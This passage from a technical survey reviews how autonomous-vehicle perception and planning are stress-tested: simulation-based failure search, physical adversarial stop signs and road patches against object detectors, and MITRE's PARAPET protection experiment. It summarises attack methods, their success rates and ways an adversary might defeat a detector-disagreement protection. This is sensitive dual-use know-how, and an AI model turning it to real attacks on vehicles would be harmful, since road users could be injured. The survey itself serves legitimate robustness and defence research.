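Shahrooei and colleagues introduced the idea to falsification in their 2022 work on learned controllers. They model the high-fidelity simulator's score as a multiple of the score from a low-fidelity simulator, which needs less computation, plus a difference term, and fit a Gaussian process to each part. At every step, the search picks the disturbance and simulator that are expected to give the most information about the minimum score per unit of computation. In the 2024 study, this method reduced the computation per confirmed counterexample by 26% in a highway scenario and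 70% at a roundabout, compared with Bayesian optimisation on the high-fidelity simulator alone. Almost nine in ten runs used the low-fidelity simulator.

Combining the low-fidelity and high-fidelity simulators saves computation, but it does not reduce the number of iterations needed. For the same number of iterations, the high-fidelity simulator alone found more real counterexamples in all three driving scenarios, because many of the failures found in the low-fidelity simulator did not recur in the high-fidelity one.

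The opposite error is worse, because a failure that the fast simulator misses is never tested in the slow one. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors by running each of 592 scenarios in two simulators. On Autoware Mini, a driving system that runs on a real test car, the simulators agreed 78.5% of the time, but mostly on safe drives. The fast simulator caught only about 11% of the failures the slow one found.

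SimFusion trains a classifier to predict whether its fast and slow simulators will agree on a scenario. An evolutionary search proposes scenarios, and SimFusion runs a scenario in the fast simulator only if the classifier's score for agreement exceeds 0.8. Across three scenarios and two driving systems, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the slow simulator alone in the same time, with 31% fewer runs of the slow simulator.

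Much of this gain may come from mixing the simulators. When Sorokin and colleagues replaced the classifier with a random choice, the full method was only 17% better than the random mix on Autoware Mini and 22% better on FrenetiX, a motion planner. On FrenetiX, the full method averaged about 44 failures per run and the slow simulator alone averaged 16, so random mixing must have found about 36. The classifier also missed failures. In a sample of emergency-braking scenarios that had been run only in the fast simulator and had passed, 20% failed when rerun in the slow one.

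### Disturbances that unfold over time

Adaptive stress testing handles long sequences with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Acting as the adversary, the program observes the scene at each time step and chooses a disturbance, which can be sensor noise or the movements of other road users. It learns a rule for reacting to the scene, so it doesn't have to choose every disturbance in advance.

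Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in this way. A car cuts in ahead of the truck, and the adversary adds an error to the truck's estimate of the car's position. The rewards are:

- log p(a) at each time step, where p(a) is the probability density of the error a, so that likelier errors cost less
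- 0 when the truck collides
- −α − c·d at the end of a drive without a collision, where d is the smallest distance between the vehicles, and α and c are weights that the tester sets.

The permitted errors follow a bell curve whose spread grows with distance. At 50 m ahead, the standard deviation along the road is 2 m. In 2,000 drives with errors drawn at random from this distribution, the truck never collided. After 1,000 training drives, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further drives. It also caused a collision in every drive when the cut-in distance was 5 m shorter or longer.

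The log p(a) term suits a search for natural failures. To model a strategic adversary, the tester should replace it with a penalty for something the adversary wants to avoid, such as being noticed.

The search can also be sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how much the adversary changes after each batch of experience. In a preliminary test, 96% of drives ended in collision with a learning rate of 0.0003, but only 3% did with 0.001 or 0.00005. A tester who had tried only one of the latter two values might have concluded that the planner was robust. Some simulators do not expose their full state, which can also hinder the search. In their ship tests, Sitorus and colleagues address this by giving the adversary a memory of past observations.

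### Generating failures with diffusion models

Adaptive stress testing tends to settle on one successful pattern, a problem called mode collapse. A possible remedy is a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a sample in many small steps, as image generators do. It can represent several quite different kinds of sample at once.

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues trained one to generate sensor errors that make a car collide with another vehicle at a four-way intersection. The car follows a simple rule-based driver model, so this is a test of the search more than of a modern planner. Training needs no collection of known failures:

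1. Draw sequences of errors from the assumed sensor noise, simulate them and record the smallest distance between the vehicles.
2. Set a cutoff at the closest 10% and train the model.
3. Ask the model for new sequences that should bring the vehicles closer than the cutoff.
4. Simulate these, lower the cutoff to the closest 10% of the new batch, and retrain on every sequence so far that beats it.
5. Repeat until the cutoff reaches zero or stops falling.

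They compared the model with the cross-entropy method, which also retrains on its most dangerous samples but describes them with a single bell curve. Coverage measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variety in the randomly sampled failures a method reproduces.

| Other vehicle comes from | Failure rate, random | Failure rate, cross-entropy | Failure rate, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion |
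|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 0% | 21.3% | none found | 0.80 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.69% | 0.94% | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.38% | 1.60% | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| North | 0.076% | 1.30% | 0.48% | 0.48 | 0.90 |

In the south, the model took about five rounds of 256 simulations to learn to produce a failure that random sampling hits about once in 690,000 attempts. In the north, after 90 hours of training, it was only about six times as efficient as random sampling and less efficient than the cross-entropy method. The western model missed more than half of the variety in the failures. Checking coverage required a comparison set of failures found by random sampling. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports that collecting these took roughly 800 million simulations over three weeks. Few testers could run that many with a realistic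 simulator.

Warner and colleagues tried an earlier diffusion method on the commercial truck. After 1,000 training drives, it caused nine collisions in 300 drives. Adaptive stress testing caused far more, but the errors that led to the diffusion method's collisions were much more probable and more varied. Four of the nine collisions were unavoidable because by the end the truck would have needed to brake harder than it could. The other five were failures of the planner.

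### How the methods compare

The figures below come from different systems, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Method | Simulations | Parameters | Tendency to repeat one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Hundreds of thousands per failure when failures are rare | Any number | Low; common failures dominate |
| Projected gradient descent | Few or none during the search, then simulations to confirm | Millions | High from a single starting point |
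| Bayesian optimisation | Tens to hundreds | Fewer than about 20 | High once it finds a failure |
| Adaptive stress testing | About 1,000 on the truck | Long sequences | High |
| Diffusion model | About 1,000 on the truck, 1,300 to 7,700 at the intersection | 92 at the intersection | Lower, but it can miss kinds of failure |

Bayesian optimisation is the natural first choice when the search covers a doctored sign with five parameters and the simulator is slow. Gradient steps are far more efficient if the adversary knows the network and can alter every pixel. For sequences of errors, the tester needs reinforcement learning to find one failure quickly or a diffusion model to find many kinds of failure.

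Published counts of simulations tend to leave out the runs used for tuning. Before their main experiment, Warner and colleagues tried 15 settings for adaptive stress testing with 300 drives each, a total of 4,500 drives. This is more than four times the 1,000 they report for training. An estimate of how much effort an adversary needs should include such runs, unless the adversary could reuse someone else's settings.

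Counts of failures can also mislead, because many failures may share the same fault. Warner and colleagues grouped 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing by the pattern of position errors along the road and found only three clusters. Sorokin and colleagues found that their method reached 94% of the known clusters of emergency-braking failures, against 60% for the compute-intensive simulator alone, but its failures were spread less evenly among the clusters. An engineer who repaired the planner based on the most frequent failures could fix hundreds of recorded collisions and leave most of the distinct faults in place.

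## How are camera-based detectors tested against physical attacks?

Tests of camera-based detectors against physical attacks measure how often a single fixed object causes an error. In simulation, by contrast, a search can revise a stop sign thousands of times. Most of the physical tests measure only the detector's output, so they don't establish what the car would do next.

### One-stage and two-stage detectors

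Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family do both in a single pass, which is faster. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) describe how YOLO v2 divides the image into a 19 × 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. Each box has a probability of containing an object and a probability for each of 80 classes. The detector scores each box by multiplying its probability of containing an object by the probability of its most likely class, then discards boxes that score below a threshold and removes near-duplicates.

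A classifier has an easier job than a detector because its image is already cropped to the sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, introduced the RP2 attack and used it to alter a stop sign. In 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car, their classifier gave the altered sign the wrong label they had chosen. But *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that such signs did not fool the detectors YOLO or Faster R-CNN. As a car approaches, the sign grows and moves across the image, so it passes through many grid cells or candidate regions, and the alteration has to work in all of them.

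### Hiding a real object and creating a false one

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues extended RP2 to detectors. To hide a stop sign, they minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any of YOLO's boxes, because the detector still finds the sign if even one box stays above the threshold. Creating a false sign takes only one box with a high enough score. An attack can also change an object's label. If the detector labels a stop sign as a person, the car misses the sign and also detects a pedestrian who isn't there.

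Lowering a detector's confidence threshold makes a real object harder to hide and a false one easier to create. In Eykholt and colleagues' detector tests, YOLO v2 kept boxes that scored at least 10%, while their version of Faster R-CNN had a default threshold of 80%, so the two detectors' miss rates are not directly comparable.

### Expectation over transformation

Most physical attacks use expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed for classifiers. The adversary controls an object's appearance x′ but not the transformation t, which covers the viewing distance, the angle, the light and the camera noise. The method assumes a distribution T over these transformations and chooses x′ to maximise

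E[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T.

P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier assigns to y, the wrong label the adversary wants. The function d measures how different the altered object looks from the original x, and λ sets the weight of that difference. The method can't average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a batch of random views, averages their gradients and adjusts x′ accordingly. To hide a stop sign from a detector, the adversary would instead minimise the average stop-sign confidence.

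Athalye and colleagues photographed an altered 3D-printed toy turtle and an altered 3D-printed baseball 100 times each, from many viewpoints. The classifier gave the intended wrong label in 82% of the turtle photographs and 59% of the baseball photographs. It labelled the unaltered copies correctly every time.

An attack that must work across a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change to the object. The choice of T also assumes which views an adversary would optimise for. If an attack optimised for daylight fails at night, the detector may still be vulnerable at night, because an adversary could have included night views in T.

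Average confidence across views is only a proxy for what the adversary wants. In an invented example, a detector with a threshold of 0.25 views a doctored stop sign from 10, 15 and 20 m. Pattern A leaves the stop-sign confidence at 0.05, 0.9 and 0.9, an average of 0.62, and hides the sign once. Pattern B has a lower average because it leaves the confidence at 0.3 in every view, but it never hides the sign. Neither pattern would make a tracker drop the sign, since that takes several misses in a row. A weak attack result may therefore reflect a poorly chosen objective, and the detector may be less robust than it appears.

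### The early road tests

Eykholt and colleagues filmed altered stop signs for several seconds at a time and counted the frames in which the detector missed the sign. They designed the attack using the internals of YOLO v2, which missed a fully altered sign in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. In a black-box test on the same videos, Faster R-CNN missed the sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. When they altered only part of the sign, the outdoor miss rates were 63.5% for YOLO and 18.9% for Faster R-CNN.

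Filming began 30 feet (about 9 m) from the sign. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop, so at that speed it could not stop before the sign even if it detected the sign in the first frame.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) adapted expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN. They drove slowly towards an altered stop sign from about 200 feet away, with a real sign next to it as a control. In one video of 405 frames, the detector found the real sign in every frame and the altered sign in only one. It labelled the altered sign as a person in 190 frames and found nothing there in the other 214. Because the detector never missed the control, distance and poor light cannot explain those misses.

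The attack worked much less well on other models. Chen and colleagues took a version designed to cause any error and tested it on seven other detectors, using 15 indoor photographs. Six detectors found a stop sign in all 15, and the seventh found one in 12.

Both groups had chosen where to place the camera, but for *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) asked 20 volunteers to photograph printed patterns in public places. The dataset has 1,011 photographs of 60 patterns, each designed to make one of three detectors report an everyday object such as a bottle. The researchers defined a "fooling event" as a detection that overlapped the pattern and had a confidence above 0.30. When they pasted the patterns into images digitally, Faster R-CNN reported the intended object for 50% of the patterns designed for that detector. In the real photographs, this fell to 17%. For RetinaNet,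 a one-stage detector, the rate fell from 39% to 3%.

The drop is probably due partly to the size of the patterns, not only to printing and lighting. Larger patterns worked better, and the digital ones covered 5–25% of the image, while those in the photographs generally covered about 2%. *Segment and Complete* (2021) later outlined each pattern in the dataset pixel by pixel, which helps researchers test defences that look for such patterns.

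These tests are now mainly of historical interest. Their detectors were trained on COCO, a general photo collection in which the stop sign is the only kind of traffic sign, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) points out. Many newer tests use detectors trained on road signs or driving scenes, although some still use COCO-trained detectors for stop signs. Newer tests also tend to report results separately by distance or lighting.

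### Success rates by distance

In the current protocol, testers print the object, film it at a range of distances and run every frame through the detector. For each distance band, they calculate the share of frames with a detection, then combine the bands into an attack success rate. Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed stop signs from 45 m down to 4 m, with the camera pointing along the lane because cars do not drive straight at roadside signs. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLO v2 detected each sign, based on at least 400 frames per band.

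| Distance | Untouched sign | Sign altered with RP2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 0% | 0% |

The reported overall attack success rate for this sign is 71.2%, the average miss rate over the nine bands. By the same calculation, the untouched sign would score 66%, because most of the misses occur at distances where YOLO v2 cannot detect any stop sign. Counting only the detections lost relative to the untouched sign gives a rate of 14%. Between 10 and 20 m, where a car at 30 mph has to start braking, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the untouched one.

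Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, object to inflated rates of this kind. In their tests of lidar-based detectors, they exclude objects that the detector missed before the attack. They also count an attack as successful if the label stays correct but the confidence falls below 0.15. This rule seems reasonable, but it is another reason to report the success criterion alongside the success rate.

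When an attack makes a detector report a road sign where there is none, the test also needs to check whether people see a sign there. If they do, the detector has hardly made a mistake. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, checked this for an attack called DiffSign by showing images to 121 people. Of these, 21% thought the DiffSign images showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. An older method fooled eight detectors 45.8% of the time on average, but 68% of participants also took its images for real signs.

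Ma and colleagues filmed from up to 30 m away, at several angles and in three levels of light. YOLO v5 reported the false stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sun, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. For a false speed-limit sign, the rate stayed above 96% in all three light levels. They also tested the stop-sign attack on six detectors that they had not used to design it, using a sunny, head-on video. Average rates ranged from 64% for YOLO v4 to 100% for Faster R-CNN. With YOLO v4, the rate fell from 100% within 10 m to 17% at 25–30 m.

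Attacks designed for one detector do not always work this well on others. In 1,000 computer-made composites, an older attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on YOLO v3, the model it was designed for, but 0.5% to 20.4% of the time on seven others. Tests on composites can also underestimate an attack. DiffSign fooled a detector called DETR in 42% of the composites, but in 99% of the sunny, head-on video.

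### Detectors that work in three dimensions

A planner needs each car's distance, which a box drawn on an image does not directly provide. Camera-based 3D detectors combine images from several cameras into a bird's-eye-view map and estimate each object's position, size and orientation. Researchers often test BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer, usually on nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded with six cameras that together cover every direction.

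Tests on real roads are slow. *Talk Proposal* (2019), by the group behind ShapeShifter, describes repeatedly designing, making and testing each object, and proposes using a driving simulator to reduce this work. To test 3D detectors, researchers mostly draw the adversarial object into recorded scenes, with the correct perspective for each camera.

Two accuracy scores are standard. The first, mean average precision (mAP), combines precision, the share of reported objects that are real, with recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all object classes. In nuScenes, a detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the real object's centre, measured on the ground, and the score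 is averaged over four such distances from 0.5 to 4 m.

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) also takes account of how accurate the detections are:

NDS = ½ · mAP + ½ · (mean of 1 − e over five kinds of error)

Each error e is an average over the objects the detector found, capped at 1. The five errors are in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked.

### Hiding vehicles without touching them

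In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) made an object that disrupts the detection of vehicles near it. They compared detection in 6,019 nuScenes frames with no added object, with a plain grey object drawn in, and with the adversarial object drawn in. The results below use their model of how other objects block the camera's view. "Vehicles lost" is the drop in correctly detected vehicles when the adversarial object replaces the grey one. A detection is correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, divided by their combined extent, exceeds the stated value.

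| Detector | mAP, original | mAP, grey object | mAP, adversarial object | Vehicles lost (overlap 0.3) | Vehicles lost (overlap 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.309 | 0.275 | 0.160 | 45.4% | 55.5% |
| BEVDet4D | 0.314 | 0.288 | 0.184 | 43.8% | 58.6% |
| BEVFormer | 0.370 | 0.352 | 0.210 | 24.5% | 46.7% |

For BEVDet, the grey object alone causes about a fifth of the total fall in mAP by blocking part of the view. Without this control, the attack would look stronger than it is. When Li, Xiang and colleagues turned off the model of blocked views, the share of vehicles lost at an overlap of 0.3 rose from 45% to 61% for BEVDet and from 25% to 41% for BEVFormer.

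They conclude that the detectors rely too heavily on learned associations between objects and their surroundings. Their evidence includes textures resembling pedestrians that appeared on the object optimised against BEVFormer. The conclusion is plausible, but the control object was grey, so the comparison cannot show how much of the effect any brightly patterned object would have had. Their physical experiment is a proof of concept. They show pictures of a displaced box and a false vehicle but report no success rate.

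### Creating a vehicle that is not there

In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) included the missing control when they tested AdvRoad, an attack that places a flat image on the road surface to make a detector report a vehicle. The image is designed to look like ordinary road. The team chose two locations, 7–10 m from the car, in each of 1,000 nuScenes frames, giving 2,000 trials. A trial succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 m of the image's centre. They tested each detector with two image-processing networks, ResNet50 and Swin-Tiny.

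| Detector | Nothing added | Random pattern | Picture of a real vehicle | AdvRoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| BEVDet, Swin-Tiny | 1.2% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 60.2% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-Tiny | 1.2% | 1.4% | 23.4% | 39.1% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |
| BEVFormer, Swin-Tiny | 1.5% | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

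A random pattern rarely works, so optimising the pattern matters. Yet an ordinary picture of a vehicle does almost as well as AdvRoad on one version of BEVDet4D. Success rates also depend on how close the false object has to be, and AdvRoad's fall to between 8% and 29% with a limit of 0.5 m.

The rates in the last column require a powerful adversary who can use the detector's internals to adjust the image to each scene. Without this adjustment, an image drawn at random from the generator succeeded in 23.4% of attempts on BEVDet with ResNet50, a lower rate than for the picture of a vehicle. Images designed for one detector also worked poorly on others, with success rates as low as 2.4%. AdvPoster, an earlier method, succeeded in 83–93% of attempts across the six versions using a single image for all scenes, but people would easily notice that image.

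For a physical test, Wang, He and colleagues trained a new detector for their own camera. It falsely detected a vehicle in 49.4% of frames in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. They did not test at night or in rain, where they expect the attack to perform poorly.

### What the accuracy scores leave out

High accuracy on ordinary scenes does not guarantee resistance to attack. In the AdvRoad tests, BEVFormer had the lowest mAP of the three detectors (about 0.27), but the attack succeeded less often against it than against BEVDet (mAP 0.32–0.33).

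A fall in mAP or NDS after an attack is more informative but can understate the danger. In the SABER test of BEVDet, replacing the grey object with the adversarial one reduced mAP by 42% but NDS by only 28%, because half of NDS depends on the objects that the detector still finds. Averaging over classes can also hide a serious failure. nuScenes averages over ten classes, including traffic cones and barriers, so if an attack reduced the average precision for cars from 0.5 to zero and did not affect the other classes, mAP would fall by only 0.05.

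Neither score gives extra weight to the objects that matter most to the planner. Both penalize a false vehicle 8 m ahead no more than one reported with the same confidence 40 m behind. Chandorkar and colleagues recommend reporting results by distance from the car and listing errors in position, size and orientation separately.

The scores also don't depend on the order of the frames. Suppose a tracker is already following a car, and the detector misses that car in 20 of the next 40 frames. Recall for the car is 50%. An Apollo-style tracker keeps following the car if misses and detections alternate, but drops it after the sixth miss if all 20 come in a row.

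## What happened when a stop-sign protection was tested this way?

MITRE's experiment with PARAPET examined whether one protection would catch a detector's error in time, which the detector's accuracy score does not measure. The experiment used one kind of doctored stop sign, starting from a written threat model and ending with a real car in a parking lot. Molina-Markham and colleagues presented it in a 20-minute talk at the *2022 Workshop on Deception Against Planning Systems and Planning in Adversarial Conditions* at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning. It is a demonstration of the method more than a full evaluation.

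### The doctored sign

The adversary in the experiment can only put up a stop sign, which carries a pattern from ShapeShifter, Chen and colleagues' attack on Faster R-CNN. Five continuous parameters describe a disturbance:

- the strength of the pattern
- the sign's height, relative to the standard height
- roll, which turns the sign in its own plane, like a steering wheel
- pitch, which leans it forwards or backwards
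- yaw, which turns it to face left or right.

ShapeShifter's strength number is the weight it gives to looking like an ordinary sign, so a smaller number produces a stronger pattern, which is more conspicuous but survives printing and changes of view better. When Chen and colleagues tried to make a detector label stop signs as people, they used 0.005 for a strong pattern and 0.01 for a weak one. In 15 indoor photographs, the strong pattern fooled the detector 14 times and the weak one twice, and they left their weak patterns out of the road tests. The three signs that MITRE printed had strengths between 0.005 and 0.01, so some of the signs in its search may have been too weak to fool anything.

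Moving the sign to an odd angle can help or hurt the adversary, because the sign becomes harder to recognise but the pattern on it also works less well. When Chen and colleagues photographed their three strong patterns from 60° to one side, the detector recognised all three as stop signs.

### How the protection decides to alert

The protection uses data from two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, along with GPS and a map of where stop signs should be. To measure how the two detectors' outputs correlate in ordinary driving, MITRE ran 45 simulated drives in varied weather and road conditions. The protection uses Poisson distributions, which give the probability of each possible number of events, to model how likely tampering is relative to the locations of real signs. When the likely traces of its generative program contain an adversary, it alerts the driver and automated driving ends.

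Suppose the map shows a stop sign at the next junction, and YOLOv3 detects it, but Faster R-CNN detects a person there instead. If the detectors rarely disagreed like this in the 45 ordinary drives, an attack becomes the more likely explanation.

Comparing detectors should work well against ShapeShifter, which optimises its pattern against Faster R-CNN alone, but it isn't guaranteed to. The pattern that Chen and colleagues designed to be detected as a person also hid the sign from three of seven other detectors in at least 11 of 15 photographs. None of the seven was a YOLO model, so these results don't establish how YOLOv3 would perform.

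A determined adversary would design a pattern against both detectors from the start, since YOLOv3 is as easy to download as Faster R-CNN. MITRE's search could not find such a pattern because it could vary the strength and placement of a ShapeShifter sign, but not which detector the pattern was designed to fool. This is probably the experiment's most serious limit, since the aim was to defeat the specific protection in the car.

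The experiment also leaves GPS and the map untouched, but Molina-Markham listed satellite positioning among the systems that researchers had shown to be vulnerable to attack, in a 2020 talk summarised in MITRE's *Evaluating Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). Maps can also fail without an attack. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that a stored map may be out of date, that a car's estimate of its own position can drift, and that stop signs appear unexpectedly at roadworks and on school buses. A protection that expects signs only where the map shows them could mistake a genuine temporary sign for tampering.

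### What the score rewards

MITRE's objective scores the outcome instead of counting only missed signs, because an alert that comes too late is of little use and a needless one is a nuisance that an adversary might want to cause. The distances in this table are invented and assume a car travelling at 30 mph on a dry road.

| Outcome | Value to the adversary |
|---|---|
| The car misses the sign and the protection stays silent | Effective |
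| The alert comes 8 m before the line, too late to stop | Moderately effective |
| The alert comes 20 m before the line, so only a quick driver braking hard could stop | Moderately effective |
| The alert comes although the car would have found the sign and stopped | Mildly effective |

Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a driver who takes one second to react needs about 26 m to stop comfortably at this speed on dry asphalt, and about 51 m on wet asphalt. An alert 40 m before the line would therefore be early enough for a comfortable stop only if the road is dry.

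The objective also rewards inconspicuous signs, since passers-by may report one that looks wrong. If people no longer recognize it as a stop sign, the adversary could have put up a different object instead.

A disturbance counts as a counterexample when its score falls below the threshold, so a low score favours the adversary. Molina-Markham and colleagues interpret above-average scores as evidence that the protection is detecting large disturbances, which fits this rule. But they also attribute a slight downward trend to a penalty on disturbances that are obvious to people, and such a penalty should raise the score. The paper gives no formula for the score, so it is unclear whether the penalty was applied in the wrong direction or only described incorrectly. If it was applied in the wrong direction, it would have drawn the search towards conspicuous disturbances.

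Another weakness is that the objective counts a drive as a violation when the vehicle fails to detect the sign, even if the car stops.

### The search

MITRE ran the drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with one camera on the front of the car. The team simulated 100 drives as a starting point for Bayesian optimisation, then used expected improvement to choose 150 more. Each simulation took about an hour, so all 250 took more than ten days. The search found no disturbance that defeated the protection.

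For comparison, the team scored a trivial protection that never alerts. It scored differently from MITRE's protection on disturbances where MITRE's raised an alert, and similarly on a subset of the others. Molina-Markham and colleagues conclude that a tester using only that subset as a fixed test set could not tell the two protections apart, so how testers select tests matters.

The conclusion is right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The trivial protection never does anything, so whenever MITRE's protection also does nothing, the two cars should behave alike. Such cases cannot distinguish the two protections, however good MITRE's is. Molina-Markham and colleagues also claim, more interestingly, that a protection can look better on a fixed test set but be easier for an adversary to defeat. Showing this would have required two real protections and an adversarial search against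 each.

The paper also lacks a control, since it reports neither a separate search against the car with the trivial protection nor a count of the signs that this car missed. If 150 guided simulations had quickly found signs that the unprotected car drove past, their failure against MITRE's protection would be good evidence that the protection helped. But the unprotected car might also have stopped every time, in which case that failure would not show that the protection helped.

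A real adversary also wouldn't have to search in the same way. Molina-Markham and colleagues acknowledge that PARAPET's estimate of the number of attempts applies to an adversary with a similar strategy. Each attempt takes an hour because it involves simulating a whole drive. Somebody who has downloaded both detectors can run a picture of a sign through them in well under a second, discard the patterns that fail and simulate only the best few.

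### Three signs on the road

To check the simulator, MITRE set up simulations to match an urban parking lot and printed three signs to scale, chosen for their low, average and high simulated scores. The team then drove a car with a camera and a precise positioning unit in the lot at midday, under partly cloudy skies.

| Sign | Strength | Height | Roll | Pitch | Yaw | Simulated score | Road score |
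|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.0077 | +0.36 ft (11 cm) | 5° | 22° | −23° | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Mean score | 0.0100 | −0.48 ft (15 cm) | −12° | −3° | −23° | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Highest score | 0.0050 | −0.05 ft (1.5 cm) | 22° | −22° | 5° | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sign with the highest score, and so the least useful to the adversary, has the most conspicuous pattern of the three. Its score may be high because a strong pattern fools Faster R-CNN but not YOLOv3, and this disagreement triggers an alert.

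The three signs ranked in the same order on the road as in simulation, and Molina-Markham and colleagues take this to suggest that disturbances that work in simulation are likely to work in practice. But three signs can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated sets of scores would agree one time in six. With five signs, they would agree by chance one time in 120.

Even this agreement depends on a small difference. The lowest two simulated scores are 0.02 apart, while the same signs scored 0.14 and 0.17 higher on the road than in simulation. Each sign has only one road score, so we can't tell how much it would vary from one approach to the next. The clearest result is that the sign with the highest simulated score also did best on the road, but this would happen by chance one time in three.

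The two signs scored higher on the road than in simulation, which is mildly reassuring because higher scores mean they were less useful to the adversary. Losses in printing could explain the difference. But the gap is too large for a tester to apply a threshold set in simulation to road scores. MITRE also does not report that any sign defeated the protection in simulation, so the drives could not show whether a sign that is dangerous in the simulator is dangerous in a parking lot.

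### Newer detectors and the coverage question

Faster R-CNN dates from 2015 and YOLOv3 from 2018. In a similar stop-sign test at NIST, Vassilev and colleagues left a YOLOv3 variant out of their comparisons because it no longer reflects the performance of current detectors. They used five newer detectors and measured how much the detectors' confidence in the sign differed. Their simulated car approaches at 30 mph, and the detectors' mean confidence must reach 0.75 before the car is within stopping distance and then stay at or above that level.

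The researchers ran 972 scenarios, combining three settings for each of five weather and lighting parameters with four degrees of obstruction. They then ran 1,056 harder ones that included graffiti and adversarial patches. Fog and low sun harmed detection most. Objects that partly hid the sign increased the measured sensitivity, which reflects disagreement between the models. Detectors can therefore disagree about an unaltered sign, and MITRE's 45 drives are a small sample for estimating how often that happens.

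*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still uses disagreement between detectors as a sign of attack, but avoids the weakness of a fixed, public pair by generating up to ten detectors from random numbers for each frame. An adversary may know everything about the system except those numbers. Each detector also receives its own scrambled version of the image, which makes it harder for one pattern to fool them all. If the detectors strongly disagree about whether an object is present, AdROD keeps a low-confidence detection that it would otherwise discard. It therefore tries to recover the sign, whereas MITRE's protection hands control to the driver.

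In a test on altered stop signs, the attack succeeded in 72.8% of frames against the ordinary detector and 19.5% against ten random detectors, when a detection by any one of the ten was enough. The attack counted as successful if the sign was missed, mislabelled or put in the wrong place. Running all ten detectors continuously slowed a small onboard computer to 5.4 frames a second, so Wu and colleagues built a second version that starts the extra detectors only when a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for more than three frames. It averaged 13.9 frames a second under attack, and in outdoor tests the attack succeeded in 5.8% of frames. This version cannot help if the ordinary detector never finds the sign.

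MITRE's plans for PARAPET included measures of search coverage and monitors that would run in the car. No later paper on the tool seems to have appeared. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) is the closest to a continuation, since Erin Lanus of Virginia Tech is one of the tool's authors. It describes a coverage measure for AI systems in general, which counts how many combinations of parameter values a set of tests includes.

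To apply the measure to MITRE's sign, a tester could divide each of the five parameters into three ranges, such as low, middle and high. Each of the ten pairs of parameters then has nine combinations of ranges, which makes 90 combinations to cover. A single sign covers ten of them, so the three printed signs cover at most 30. The measure needs discrete values, but the sign's height and angles are continuous, so the result depends on where the tester draws the boundaries. If a sign is dangerous only at a yaw between 11° and 13°, a test at 20° could miss the failure and still mark the whole range as covered.

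## What does a search that finds no failure tell us?

MITRE's search ended after 250 simulated drives, 150 of them guided, without finding a stop sign that defeated the protection. Perhaps the set contains no such sign, or perhaps the search didn't reach one. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) ask in *Part-X* what a tester may conclude when the budget runs out without a failure. They note that existing search methods, with perhaps two exceptions, don't address this question.

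### Difficulty as a number of attempts

Difficulty can be defined as the average number of attempts that a specified strategy needs to find a counterexample within a specified set of disturbances. Suppose a doctored sign has five parameters, and the car runs the line only if each parameter lies within a certain fifth of its range. The dangerous signs then make up 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 of the set. A search that picks signs uniformly at random needs 1/0.00032 = 3,125 attempts on average to find one, which takes about 130 days at an hour per simulation. A random search of 250 attempts would miss the dangerous signs 92% of the time.

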